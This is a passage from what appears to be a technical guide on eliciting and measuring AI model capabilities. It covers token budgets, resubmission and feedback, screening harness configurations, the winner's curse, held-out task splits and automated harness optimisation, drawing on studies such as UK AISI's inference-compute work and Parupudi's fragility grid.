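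ARC Prize now reports both a Standard score, for comparing different providers' models, and a Provider Adapter score, for showing what a model can do with its developer's own features. Mixing the two exaggerates progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

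### Tokens and attempts

A token limit blocks a capability simply by stopping the run before the model has finished. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI tested how often this happens. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They added earlier UK AISI data from two cyber benchmarks, one with ten models and the other with five. The cyber data included Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released in April 2026.

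All six models ran in the same simple harness, in which the model acts, reads the result and continues. The researchers relaxed three restrictions at once:

- They raised the token cap to between 5 and 30 million per run on the main benchmarks, and to 50 and 100 million on the cyber ones.
- They used compaction once the context passed 130,000 tokens, so that a run could outlast the model's context window.
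- They let the model submit up to 999 answers in a run. A second AI model ended the run if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

Each model attempted every task in five independent runs under each of two feedback conditions. In the first, the harness reported only that it had saved the answer. In the second, it reported whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, gave a partial score. The table shows the average gains for the main benchmarks. Gains are in percentage points, except in the token column for HealthBench, which uses its own scale. The resubmission column compares the model's first answer with the best result it reached later in the run.

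| Benchmark | Tasks | Largest typical budget | Cap tested | Gain from extra tokens | Gain from resubmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64K | 5M | 11.9 | 17.3 |
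| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16K | 10M | 0.3 | 14.2 |

Extra tokens helped most on benchmarks where evaluators normally allow few tokens and the model can use more. The coding benchmarks already had large budgets, so there was little left to gain. HealthBench had a very small budget, but a cap more than 600 times higher made almost no difference. Resubmission raised the HealthBench result by 14.2 points, measured as pass or fail against the median score. HealthBench answers are short, and 90% of that gain came within three submissions, so the useful retries probably fit within the original budget.

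McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether each curve had levelled off by the time it reached the cap. For a cap of $B$ tokens and a score $y$, they calculated

$$g=\frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

and counted a curve as level if $g$ was below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. All six models levelled off on HealthBench, within the typical budget. On Terminal-Bench all six were still rising at the cap, as were all ten models on the 71 "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. Three of five were still rising on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam most models levelled off, but only after the typical budget. On FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving.

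This definition of "still rising" is easy to meet. The last doubling of the budget has to add only 0.3 points, which is two more successes in 500 runs. On FrontierMath, with 12 tasks and 60 runs per curve, one late success is enough. The average FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points has a spread of ±11.0, so it is a poor guide to what any one model would gain.

A curve that levels off is ambiguous too. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating itself, with budget left over. The model had run out of new answers in this harness, but a harness that pushed it towards a different approach might have made use of the remaining tokens. On The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5 seems to have levelled off because it got stuck early, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps.

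Newer models gained more from large budgets. On all six benchmarks analysed task by task, they solved more tasks at least twice in five runs. They were also more consistent on the tasks they could solve, except on HealthBench, but they used fewer tokens per solution on only four benchmarks. If an evaluator keeps the budget fixed across model generations, the results will increasingly understate what newer models can do. Readers often cannot check for this, because 42 of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed did not state a token limit.

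The researchers treat their results as a lower bound because they used one simple harness and no elaborate search methods. They also note that FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, which newer models may have seen in training, and that the AI judge that detected repeated answers may have been stricter on some benchmarks than on others. The cyber data came from a separate protocol that always gave the model feedback on whether it had succeeded, so they cannot tell how much the cyber results depended on that feedback.

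### Feedback as a resource

A model that is told its answer is wrong can try something else. Without that feedback, it may stop too early or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7. Feedback had no significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks, although on Terminal-Bench it reduced the number of submissions needed to get 90% of the total gain from 14 to 5.

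Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam may be guessing. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions to limit this, but when the answer is a small whole number, a model can still try one number after another until the harness accepts it. The scores kept improving for 12 or 13 submissions, mostly through short attempts.

Many users have nobody to tell them when an answer is right. Under the rule from the previous section, an evaluator should give correctness feedback only if the people the claim is about could get it for a new task. An attacker can usually see whether an exploit gave them access, though each failed attempt may alert the defenders. A programmer can run tests, but SWE-Bench Pro supplies tests for each issue, while someone with a new bug may have none. A patient who asks a medical question has no answer key. Someone following an AI system's laboratory instructions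 can find out whether they work only by carrying them out, which takes equipment, materials and time.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any submission was correct, even in the condition without feedback. A model that gave the right answer third and a wrong answer last still got credit, but a user would have to know which answer to keep. When the researchers scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. In a small pilot, using another language model to pick among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

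The score of the final submission is the fairer figure for a claim about users who can't check answers. If the users can check answers, the evaluator should count how many checks the model used and ask whether those users could run as many.

### A fixed budget on unsolved problems

Anyone working in formal mathematics can get feedback, because Lean, a free programming language for proofs, can check a proof automatically. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built a benchmark from 68 unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, the other four models solved none, and every failed attempt ran out of budget.

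Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied agent set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the benchmark's limit would have stopped each of these runs before it succeeded. Other attempts at the same three problems failed, so the budget was not the only obstacle. Epoch changed the agent set-up as well as the budget and did not try every problem equally often, so its results don't show how much each of these differences mattered. Epoch spent over $220,000 in total to get from two solutions to five, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, and 172 attempts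 at the other problems produced no solutions.

Epoch AI still gives Astra's score as 3%, or two of the 68 problems, which is the right figure for comparing models under one protocol. But it would be false to claim that Astra can't solve more than two. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that humans or AI had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, with many of the solutions coming from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs.

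The Lean requirement is itself a restriction, because a model may find a valid argument and then exhaust the budget while formalising it. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, on unit distances, the ordinary proof took 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. Mathematicians who would accept a written proof could get more results from the same model for $300.

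### Where each restriction matters most

For short questions, the main restrictions are room to reason, the number of attempts and a way to recognise a good answer. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by splitting a fixed token budget among several independent runs and checking whether any succeeded. At the full budget, ten short runs solved 60.6% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions, against 41.7% for one long run. On HealthBench the figures were 78.4% and 50.1%. Ten runs began to outperform one at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, so lifting these restrictions doesn't take many tokens.

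Long tasks in software or mathematics need enough budget per attempt before more attempts help. Splitting the budget across ten attempts added 6.3 points on Terminal-Bench but only 2.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting helped only once the total budget reached at least 23 million tokens, because each shorter attempt still needed enough tokens to make progress. Before running more attempts on such tasks, an evaluator should check that the machine is not killing runs and should try a second harness, which can add 10 points or more for some models.

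When a model has to learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment as it goes along, context management is the first thing to check. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that more reasoning is a poor substitute for memory. In cyber-attack exercises and research mathematics, the first thing to check is the token or money limit, since many runs were still producing new successes when the budget ran out.

On all five main benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget into many short runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, even though only one of the ten had to succeed. An evaluator who keeps using many short runs because they worked well for older models will understate what these newer models can do.

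## Screening every configuration on a fixed list

If the configurations worth trying fit on a short list, an evaluator can run them all. This is called exhaustive screening, and its terms come from the statistics of experiments. A factor is a setting the evaluator varies, such as the prompt, and its levels are the values it can take. A configuration combines one level of each factor.

### The procedure

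1. Name the factors, such as prompt, tools, memory and token budget.
2. List the levels of each factor.
3. Form every combination of levels and remove any that cannot run.
4. Run each remaining configuration on every task, several times.
5. Estimate how much each factor matters, alone and in combination with others.

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a small screen of this kind for an agent that translates mathematics into Lean. The agent can use a specialised translation model, error messages from the Lean compiler, and a search tool for unknown definitions. Each of the three is either on or off, which gives eight configurations. The configuration with no tools is a single answer without an agent loop, so comparing it with the others mixes the effect of the tools with the effect of the loop.

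The repeats in step 4 show how much a score varies when nothing has changed. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in scores into four parts: the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and differences between repeated runs. An evaluator who runs each pairing of model and harness only once can't distinguish a real interaction from random variation between runs.

Starting from one configuration and changing one factor at a time tests fewer configurations. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) does this with ten runs for each combination of configuration and prompt. However, separate gains may not add up. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, studied systems that look up documents before answering. Three changes that had each improved document ranking should together have raised the ranking score by 47%,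 but a system with all three improved by only 17%, probably in part because re-ranking the search results did some of the same filtering as another change.

### Estimating effects and interactions

Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, released software that builds the list, runs it and does the analysis. They tested it on 50 HotpotQA questions with three factors:

- **Retrieval:** no passages, the top two passages from a search of about 500, or two passages that a language model picked from the top twelve.
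- **Model:** Gemma 3 4B, gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b.
- **A "finalize" step:** on or off. This step returned the answer unchanged, so its true effect was zero.

The 18 configurations produced 900 answers, which a separate model graded as 0 (wrong), 1 (partly correct) or 2 (correct). The table gives the average grades, combining the runs with and without the dummy step.

| Retrieval | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
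|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Top two passages | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.61 |
| Two picked from twelve | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.78 |

Retrieval had the largest effect, and the best kind helped Gemma by 1.23 points but gpt-oss-120b by only 0.65. This is an interaction, because the benefit of retrieval depends on the model. An evaluator who compared the models without retrieval would see a gap of 0.77 points, which shrinks to 0.19 with the best retrieval.

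To test whether such differences exceed chance, CAFE fits a regression. For tasks that a system either passes or fails, the equation is

$$\log\frac{p_{cx}}{1-p_{cx}}=\mathbf z_c^{\top}\boldsymbol\beta+u_x$$

where $p_{cx}$ is the chance that configuration $c$ succeeds on task $x$. The vector $\mathbf z_c$ records which levels and pairs of levels the configuration uses, $\boldsymbol\beta$ holds their effects, and $u_x$ allows for some tasks being easier than others. A similar equation handles the three-grade scale. It also detected the interaction, so the gap probably did not narrow just because good configurations were close to the maximum grade.

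The software correctly found no significant effect for the dummy step. When Lukassen and colleagues randomly shuffled the grades 500 times, it reported false effects at a rate of 4.9%, close to the intended 5%. But the case study has only one answer per configuration and question, so it cannot separate random variation between runs from real differences on particular questions. The software also failed to estimate $u_x$ on these data, and its output includes a warning that the significance values are unstable.

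CAFE named gpt-oss-120b with the best retrieval and the dummy step switched on as the best configuration, but the average was 1.78 with the dummy step on or off. A full screen always produces a top entry, even if there is no real difference between it and the next one.

### When the full list is too long

The number of configurations is the product of the number of levels for each factor. Ten factors with four levels each give $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ configurations. With 100 tasks and five repeats, screening them all takes about 524 million runs, which would cost over $5 million even at one cent per run. An eleventh factor with four levels would quadruple the cost.

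Levy and colleagues had eight factors with two to five levels each, which gave 30,720 configurations, and estimated that running them all would cost more than $600,000. They instead planned 242 runs, using an algorithm to choose a "D-optimal" subset, which makes the estimates of the chosen effects as precise as possible for that number of runs.

A subset like this is a fractional design, which makes some effects hard or impossible to tell apart. Suppose a harness can include notes, search and retries, and the evaluator runs four of the eight combinations. The model scores 70% when it has both notes and search and 30% otherwise, and retries don't affect the score.

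| Notes | Search | Retries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | On | 30% |
| On | Off | Off | 30% |
| Off | On | Off | 30% |
| On | On | On | 70% |

The runs with retries average 50% and the runs without them average 30%, so retries appear to add 20 points. But in these four runs, retries are on exactly when notes and search are both on or both off, so the difference could instead come from how notes and search interact. Separating the two explanations requires more runs or an assumption that combinations do not matter.

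The number of effects sets a minimum for the number of runs. If factor $i$ has $l_i$ levels, estimating every single-factor effect and every two-factor interaction takes

$$1+\sum_i(l_i-1)+\sum_{i<j}(l_i-1)(l_j-1)$$

parameters. That is 436 for ten factors at four levels, far below a million, and 232 for the eight factors of Levy and colleagues. Their 242 planned runs would have been just enough, but they completed only 167. Twelve runs failed on time limits. They dropped another 63, which used a method called GraphRAG, after a separate test found that GraphRAG did not improve document ranking. Yet their main finding is that a component's effect in a separate test is a poor guide to its effect in a full system.

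A covering array is a list of configurations, much shorter than the full list, in which every pair of levels from two different factors appears at least once. According to *FairSense* (2025), 12 configurations can cover all pairs for ten on/off settings, compared with 1,024 in the full list. Ten factors with four levels each need at least 16 configurations, because any two factors have 16 pairs of levels, and a standard construction uses 64. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists programs that build these arrays, including ACTS and PICT.

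The guarantee depends on how the evaluator defines the factors, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for tests of models that read images. If an evaluator treats 16 prompts as one factor and 16 tool sets as another, covering every pair means running all 256 combinations. The evaluator can shorten the list by splitting the prompts into four styles and four lengths, and the tool sets in a similar way, but the shorter list won't include every prompt with every tool set.

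Covering arrays come from software testing, where a combination of two particular settings often triggers a bug regardless of the others. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) reports that covering every combination of four to six settings can come close to exhaustive testing in some cases. Eliciting a capability, by contrast, often requires many settings to be right at once, since a long task may need the right tools, enough memory, a large budget and a working parser. If success requires one particular level on each of five four-level factors, only one configuration in 1,024 will work. If the evaluator doesn't know which levels matter, a 64-run list that covers every pair of levels has at most about a 6% chance of including that configuration. Pairwise designs are therefore better at finding settings that break a system than at finding the rare configuration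 in which it succeeds.

### The fragility grid

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) screened a list of 26 configurations, which was short enough to test in full. The screen covered 12 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 3,679 four-option questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA under every configuration, which gives about 1.15 million right-or-wrong results. Parupudi calls this a fragility grid.

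Four prompt formats combined with six orders of the options make 24 of the configurations. In these, the model writes an answer and a parser, a small program, reads it. The other two use likelihood scoring, in which the model never picks an option. The software calculates how probable the model finds the text of each option as a continuation of the question $q$, and selects the option $o_j$ with the highest average log-probability per token:

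$$\arg\max_j\ \frac{1}{|o_j|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_j|}\log p\left(o_{j,t}\mid q,\,o_{j,<t}\right)$$

Option order cannot affect this calculation, because the software scores each option separately. Parupudi intended all 26 configurations to be ones an honest evaluator might choose, and common evaluation software uses likelihood scoring by default.

Gemma4-31b scored between 31% and 89% on the same questions with the same weights. The narrowest range, for mixtral-8x7b, was still 18.5 points. Four models each came first under at least one configuration.

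| Configurations | Number | First place | Winning score | Lead over second place, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options labelled A., B., C., D. | 6 | gemma4-31b in all 6 | 87–89% | 158 to 206 |
| Options labelled (A), (B), (C), (D) | 6 | gemma4-31b in all 6 | 81–82% | 187 to 240 |
| Options labelled 1., 2., 3., 4. | 6 | qwen3-14b in all 6 | 60–63% | 91 to 292 |
| Letters, with an instruction to read carefully | 6 | gemma4-31b in 4, qwen3-14b in 2 | 74–75% | 7 to 27 |
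| Likelihood scoring | 2 | llama3.3-70b in 1, mixtral-8x7b in 1 | 60–61% | 1 and 3 |

The reversal between gemma4-31b and qwen3-14b is reliable, since leads of 90 questions or more are too large to be luck. The wins by one and three questions are effectively ties, as Parupudi acknowledges. Someone who considers likelihood scoring unsuitable for chat models would drop the two configurations that use it and have two winners left. Mixtral-8x7b's change in rank is still striking, because it ranked 11th of 12 under the reference configuration, which used lettered options in their original order.

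Parupudi also compared the three kinds of choice by counting, for each, the questions that a model answered correctly under every variant. On average, 60% of answers stayed correct across all six option orders, 40% across all four prompt formats, and 31% across both written answers and likelihood scoring. Only 11% stayed correct across all 26 configurations.

Parupudi goes further in the paper's title and headline claim, arguing that questions with unstable answers "manufacture" the order of the leaderboard. For each pair of neighbouring models, Parupudi kept only the questions on which both models' results never changed, and found that the models tied or nearly tied. But those sets contain only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 questions. With 26 chances to change, almost every question counts as unstable, including many that a model gets right under any sensible written format. The ties are therefore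 weak evidence that the models are equally good, which Parupudi does not claim.

### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

Some of the shortfall in the 31% score may come from how the software read or scored the answers rather than from inability. The models could write at most eight tokens. The parser converted the output to capitals and looked for a lone letter from A to D, or a lone digit from 1 to 4 in the digit format. It counted everything else as wrong. A model that knew the answer but began by restating the question would get no credit, and neither would one that wrote "B" when the options had numbers. The parser could also misread a reply, for example by counting the "a" in "This is a hard question" as answer A.

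Likelihood scoring needs no parser, but it measures something different. A model can pick the right option when shown all four together, yet assign a higher likelihood to a wrong option's wording as a continuation. Gemma4-31b ranked ninth and tenth under likelihood scoring, so its lowest score probably came from that method. If so, that score is weak evidence about whether the model can answer the questions when asked.

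Parupudi released counts of unreadable answers but did not use them to split the scores, so the drop with numbered options could reflect worse answers, more formatting errors or both. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by reporting correct, wrong and unreadable answers separately. Suppose 40 answers in 100 are correct, 10 are wrong and 50 are unreadable. The official score is 40%, but the model might have answered anywhere from 40 to 90 questions correctly. Reporting 80%, the share of readable answers that are correct, would assume that the questions with unreadable answers were no harder than the rest. It is better to read some of the transcripts, fix the prompt or parser using practice questions, and run the configuration again.

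In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) compared three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on five alignment-related benchmarks. They tested all three models under the same 48 configurations on four of the benchmarks and the same 12 on the fifth. On XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, each of the six possible rankings of the models appeared under at least one configuration. To check whether parsing failures explained these changes in ranking, Li and colleagues kept only the 39 configurations in which at least 95% of every model's answers could be parsed. All six rankings still appeared, so parsing failures were probably not the main cause.

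On TruthfulQA, the ranking of the models depended heavily on the scoring method. Their order never changed under likelihood scoring alone, while written answers produced four orders and the two methods together produced five. An order is counted even if it occurred only once, and with about 295 questions per benchmark, two models with close scores can swap places by chance in one configuration out of 48. Li and colleagues limit their claims to the models, questions and configurations they ran.

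### Correct under at least one configuration

An evaluator with a complete grid might count a question as solved if the model got it right under any configuration. For gemma4-31b, this raises the score from 88% under the reference configuration to 98%. The idea resembles pass@k, with configurations in place of attempts, and blind guessing inflates it in the same way. On a four-option question, a program that guesses independently under each of the 26 configurations is right at least once with probability

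$$1-0.75^{26}\approx 0.999$$

Over 3,679 questions, the guesser would be right at least once on all but about two.

A program that always answers "A" does even better, scoring 100%. Parupudi's six option orders put each of the four options first at least once, so the program is correct under at least one configuration on every question.

The best score of any single configuration is much harder to inflate. For the random guesser it would be about 26%, against 25% expected by chance, because one configuration has to do well across all the questions. The formula for the best score over a search space, $\max_h s(m,h)$, also uses one configuration for all tasks. Counting a task as solved if at least one configuration solves it makes sense only if guessing rarely works and the user can recognise a correct result, as with a proof that Lean accepts.

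### The lucky winner

The best measured score still contains some luck, as in the earlier example of ten equally good configurations. If 26 configurations all have a true success rate of 50% and the evaluator tests each independently on 100 tasks, the standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/100}$, or 5 points, and the expected best score is

$$50+1.98\times5\approx 60\%$$

The factor 1.98 is roughly how many standard deviations the highest of 26 draws from a normal distribution lies above the mean.

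Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse. Usually some of the configurations really are better, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for that case. If $\sigma$ is the spread of the measured scores, $h^2$ the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ the factor for $K$ configurations, the winner's score is too high by

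$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

on average. Suppose the true scores of 26 configurations have a standard deviation of 5 points and measurement noise adds another 5. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 7.1 points, and half of their variance is real. The winner will score about 14 points above the average, of which 7 are real and 7 are luck.

More tasks shrink the error. On Parupudi's 3,679 questions, the best of 26 configurations that all had a true accuracy of 50% would score about 51.6%, so this kind of luck explains almost none of gemma4-31b's 58-point range. Running every configuration on the same tasks also helps the comparison, because an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together, but the scores still depend on which tasks were drawn.

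### Held-out tasks

The remedy is again to compute the final score on a separate set of tasks. On these held-out tasks, the winner of the 26 equal configurations averages 50%, its true rate. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that although choosing a prompt doesn't train the model, using the same data to choose the prompt and report its score biases the result. Evaluators can also try to correct the winner's score statistically. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that a correction reduces the inflation, but nearly tied models remain hard to rank.

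The International Network's guidance recommends splitting the tasks into three sets with no overlap, and refers to UK AISI's elicitation protocol for details:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, for trying things by hand and reading the output.
- A tuning set with 70–80% of the tasks, for comparing configurations.
- An evaluation set with 20–30% of the tasks, for the final score only.

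In a full screen, the evaluator uses the exploratory tasks to catch broken prompts and parsers before finalizing the list. The evaluator then runs every configuration on the tuning set and only the best-scoring one on the evaluation set. If the final score is disappointing and the evaluator goes back to try the runner-up, the evaluation set becomes part of the search and the bias returns.

The percentages are only a starting point, because the number of tasks in each set matters more than the set's share of the benchmark. An evaluator might split a 100-task benchmark into 3 exploratory, 72 tuning and 25 evaluation tasks. If the true success rate were 50%, the final score would be unbiased but have a 95% margin of error of about 20 points. Repeated attempts at each task would narrow this only partly, since they reduce the variation between runs but not the variation from which 25 tasks the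 evaluator drew. With 5,000 tasks, the evaluator could reverse the split and keep most of them for the final score.

The held-out score measures only the chosen configuration, and another on the list may be better but have scored lower by chance during tuning. To claim that no listed configuration reaches a threshold, an evaluator therefore needs results for all of them, with wider margins of error. If each of 26 scores has a 95% interval, at least one interval will probably miss the true value. A simple correction is to use a 99.8% interval for each score, which widens the margin from about 10 points to about 15.5 for a score of 50% on 100 tasks.

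### What the list leaves out

Screening every configuration on a list establishes, within sampling error, how those configurations perform on tasks like the ones tested. Running more tasks or repeats does not establish how configurations left off the list would perform. The list is limited to configurations that people thought of and had the resources to test.

Lukassen and colleagues' preliminary test suggests a gap of this kind. The top two search results contained the needed passages 76% of the time, and the top twelve did 97% of the time, but no configuration gave the models all twelve. The extra text might have helped the models or distracted them, and results from the 18 listed configurations cannot show which.

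None of Parupudi's 26 configurations gave the model worked examples or let it reason before answering, so gemma4-31b's best score of 89% does not estimate how well it can do when it reasons first. Li and colleagues fixed their factors, levels and rules before seeing any results, so they could not adjust the list to suit a conclusion. They still describe the list as hand-picked and not representative of what evaluators generally do.

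In the *Blow Out* case, an evaluator could have screened the original harness at every temperature, passage limit and number of retries. If the second search still restated the question in every configuration, the screen would probably have produced no correct answers. The revision that worked was a new instruction for writing the query, which a person or program had to write before an evaluator could add it to a list.

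## Exploring an open-ended space with human or automated guidance

In guided exploration, an evaluator or a program tries one harness, works out what went wrong and uses that to write the next one. This can lead to configurations that nobody had in mind at the start. The configurations it reaches depend on where the search began and on each decision along the way.

### Why no list can cover every harness

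Prompts and harness code are free text, so there are infinitely many possible harnesses. Even a length limit leaves too many to test. With 95 printable characters, there are about $10^{198}$ possible prompts of 100 characters. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber what anyone could run. An evaluator also cannot sort all harnesses into groups that behave alike and test one from each, because no general method can decide whether two programs always do the same thing.

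Harness parts also depend on each other in ways that a list of factors and levels represents poorly. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding a verification step, which may require the harness to remember more and to stop under a different condition. A screen that only switches verification on or off would leave out those two changes, and the step might fail for reasons unrelated to checking answers.

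### From a starting harness to a finished one

Engineers explored harnesses by hand before anyone automated the work. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that wrote custom code checkers and gave its agent access to logs and browser tools, and work at Anthropic that required several rounds of adjusting an AI grader's prompts. An automated optimiser gives most of these jobs to another AI model. Kim and colleagues used an optimiser called Meta-Harness. Its proposer, a coding agent, reads earlier harnesses with their scores and transcripts, then writes new ones without changing the weights of the model under test.

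The steps are much the same for a person and a program:

1. Run a starting harness on a set of search tasks and save the scores and transcripts.
2. Read the transcripts of failed runs and form a view of what caused the failures.
3. Write a revised harness that should remove the cause.
4. Check that the new code runs at all, then try it on the tasks.
5. Save the code, score and transcripts, even if the revision made things worse.
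6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
7. Select the harness with the best score on validation tasks and test it once on held-out tasks.

*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from office work, in which an agent has to collect equipment requests, look up prices, apply a budget policy and reply to managers. Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model, scored 75.0% in a general-purpose harness. In the transcripts, it chose the wrong tools and got stuck in loops. After 23 iterations, the optimiser had written a step-by-step plan into the instructions, removed most of the tools and added code to stop the model from sending anyone the same message twice. Gemma then scored 98.3% on held-out tasks, about the same as the 97.3% that the far larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored in the original harness.

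### Prompt optimisers and tree search

GEPA, a prompt optimiser, uses written feedback on failed runs to revise the instructions but does not change the surrounding program. It could in principle have repaired the *Blow Out* harness, which needed only a better instruction for writing the second query, but it could not have written the code that blocks repeated messages in the budget task. Optimisers that edit the whole harness can do both, but they can fail in many more ways and each trial costs more.

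Yang and colleagues borrowed GEPA's way of choosing which candidate to revise next. Their optimiser picks among harnesses that do best on at least one training task, so a harness that solves one unusual task can still be chosen even if its average score is poor.

HarnessFlow organises its candidates as a tree, in which each revised harness is a child of the one it came from. It gives each of the five highest-scoring harnesses a chance of being revised next. If harness $i$ has validation score $q_i$ and already has $d_i$ children, that chance is

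$$\pi_i=(1-\varepsilon)\frac{e^{q_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/\tau}}+\varepsilon\,\frac{1/(1+d_i)}{\sum_j 1/(1+d_j)}$$

The first part favors high scores, and the second favors harnesses with few revisions so far. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a difference in score matters, and $\varepsilon$, which Hong and colleagues set to 0.35, balances the two parts. Suppose there are only two harnesses, with scores of 0.70 and 0.66, and $\tau$ is 0.04. On score alone, the better one would have a 73% chance of being chosen. If it already has three revisions and the other has none, its chance drops to about 55%.

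Hong and colleagues compared HarnessFlow with Meta-Harness on six benchmarks, with GPT-5.4-mini as the model under test and 15 new candidates per search. The starting harnesses averaged 58.6% on held-out tasks, compared with 65.5% for Meta-Harness and 69.5% for HarnessFlow. On three of the benchmarks, they also tested each half of the formula for choosing parents separately. Choosing by score alone averaged 73.9% and by number of children alone 73.7%, while using both averaged 79.3%.

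These figures suggest that returning to neglected candidates helps, but the margins of error come from running each finished harness five times. They don't show how much the result would change if the whole search were repeated.

### Choices that decide where a search goes

Suppose a harness scores 40%. Adding memory alone lowers the score to 38%, adding a planner alone lowers it to 39%, and adding both raises it to 60%. A search that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 40%. A search will find the better harness only if it makes both changes together or continues from a harness that did slightly worse. Two evaluators with the same model and budget can reach different conclusions because one discarded the 39% harness.

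In symbols, let $F_t$ be the record of everything tried up to step $t$, and let $P$ be the procedure that turns this record into a new proposal. The next harness is

$$h_{t+1}=P(F_t)$$

and after $N$ steps the tried set is $T=\{h_0,h_1,\dots,h_N\}$. Changing the starting harness $h_0$, the feedback in $F_t$, the procedure $P$ or the stopping point $N$ gives a different $T$, and usually a different best score. Even with all four unchanged, $P$ normally involves some chance.

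Hong and colleagues repeated their search on three benchmarks, starting from OpenHands, a widely used agent for software work, instead of each benchmark's own simple agent. OpenHands was the slightly better starting harness, averaging 56.3% against 54.8% for the simple agents. But the search from OpenHands finished lower, at 62.6% against 65.0%. Most of that difference came from one benchmark, so the result is weak evidence that OpenHands is a bad place to start, though it is a good reason not to assume that the best starting harness leads to the best finished one.

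In the HotpotQA searches, Kim and colleagues let the proposer rewrite how the harness formed queries, handled evidence and produced an answer, but they kept the same keyword-search program. If a passage shares few words with any sensible query, no harness in that space will find it easily. A part can also be editable but have no effect in practice. Yang and colleagues' optimiser could create sub-agents (extra copies of a model with their own context), yet none of the successful harnesses used them. The researchers suspect that small models manage sub-agents poorly, but add that the optimiser may have designed them badly. The search results are consistent with both explanations.

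Yang and colleagues conclude that the quality of diagnosis limits harness search for small models. When they replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as proposer with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, they could run more iterations for the same money, but the final harnesses were worse. They report this as a lesson from building their optimiser and give no scores for the comparison, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

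People also bring habits to a search, some of them from working with older models. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) tested a strict prompt on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, telling the model to use only the numbers in the problem and no outside common sense. GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with the strict prompt and 93 with a plain request to think step by step. A model labelled GPT-5 scored 94.0% on 1,317 problems with the strict prompt and 96.4% with the plain one. In one case, the newer model followed the ban on common sense so literally that it read "two times older" as three times the age.

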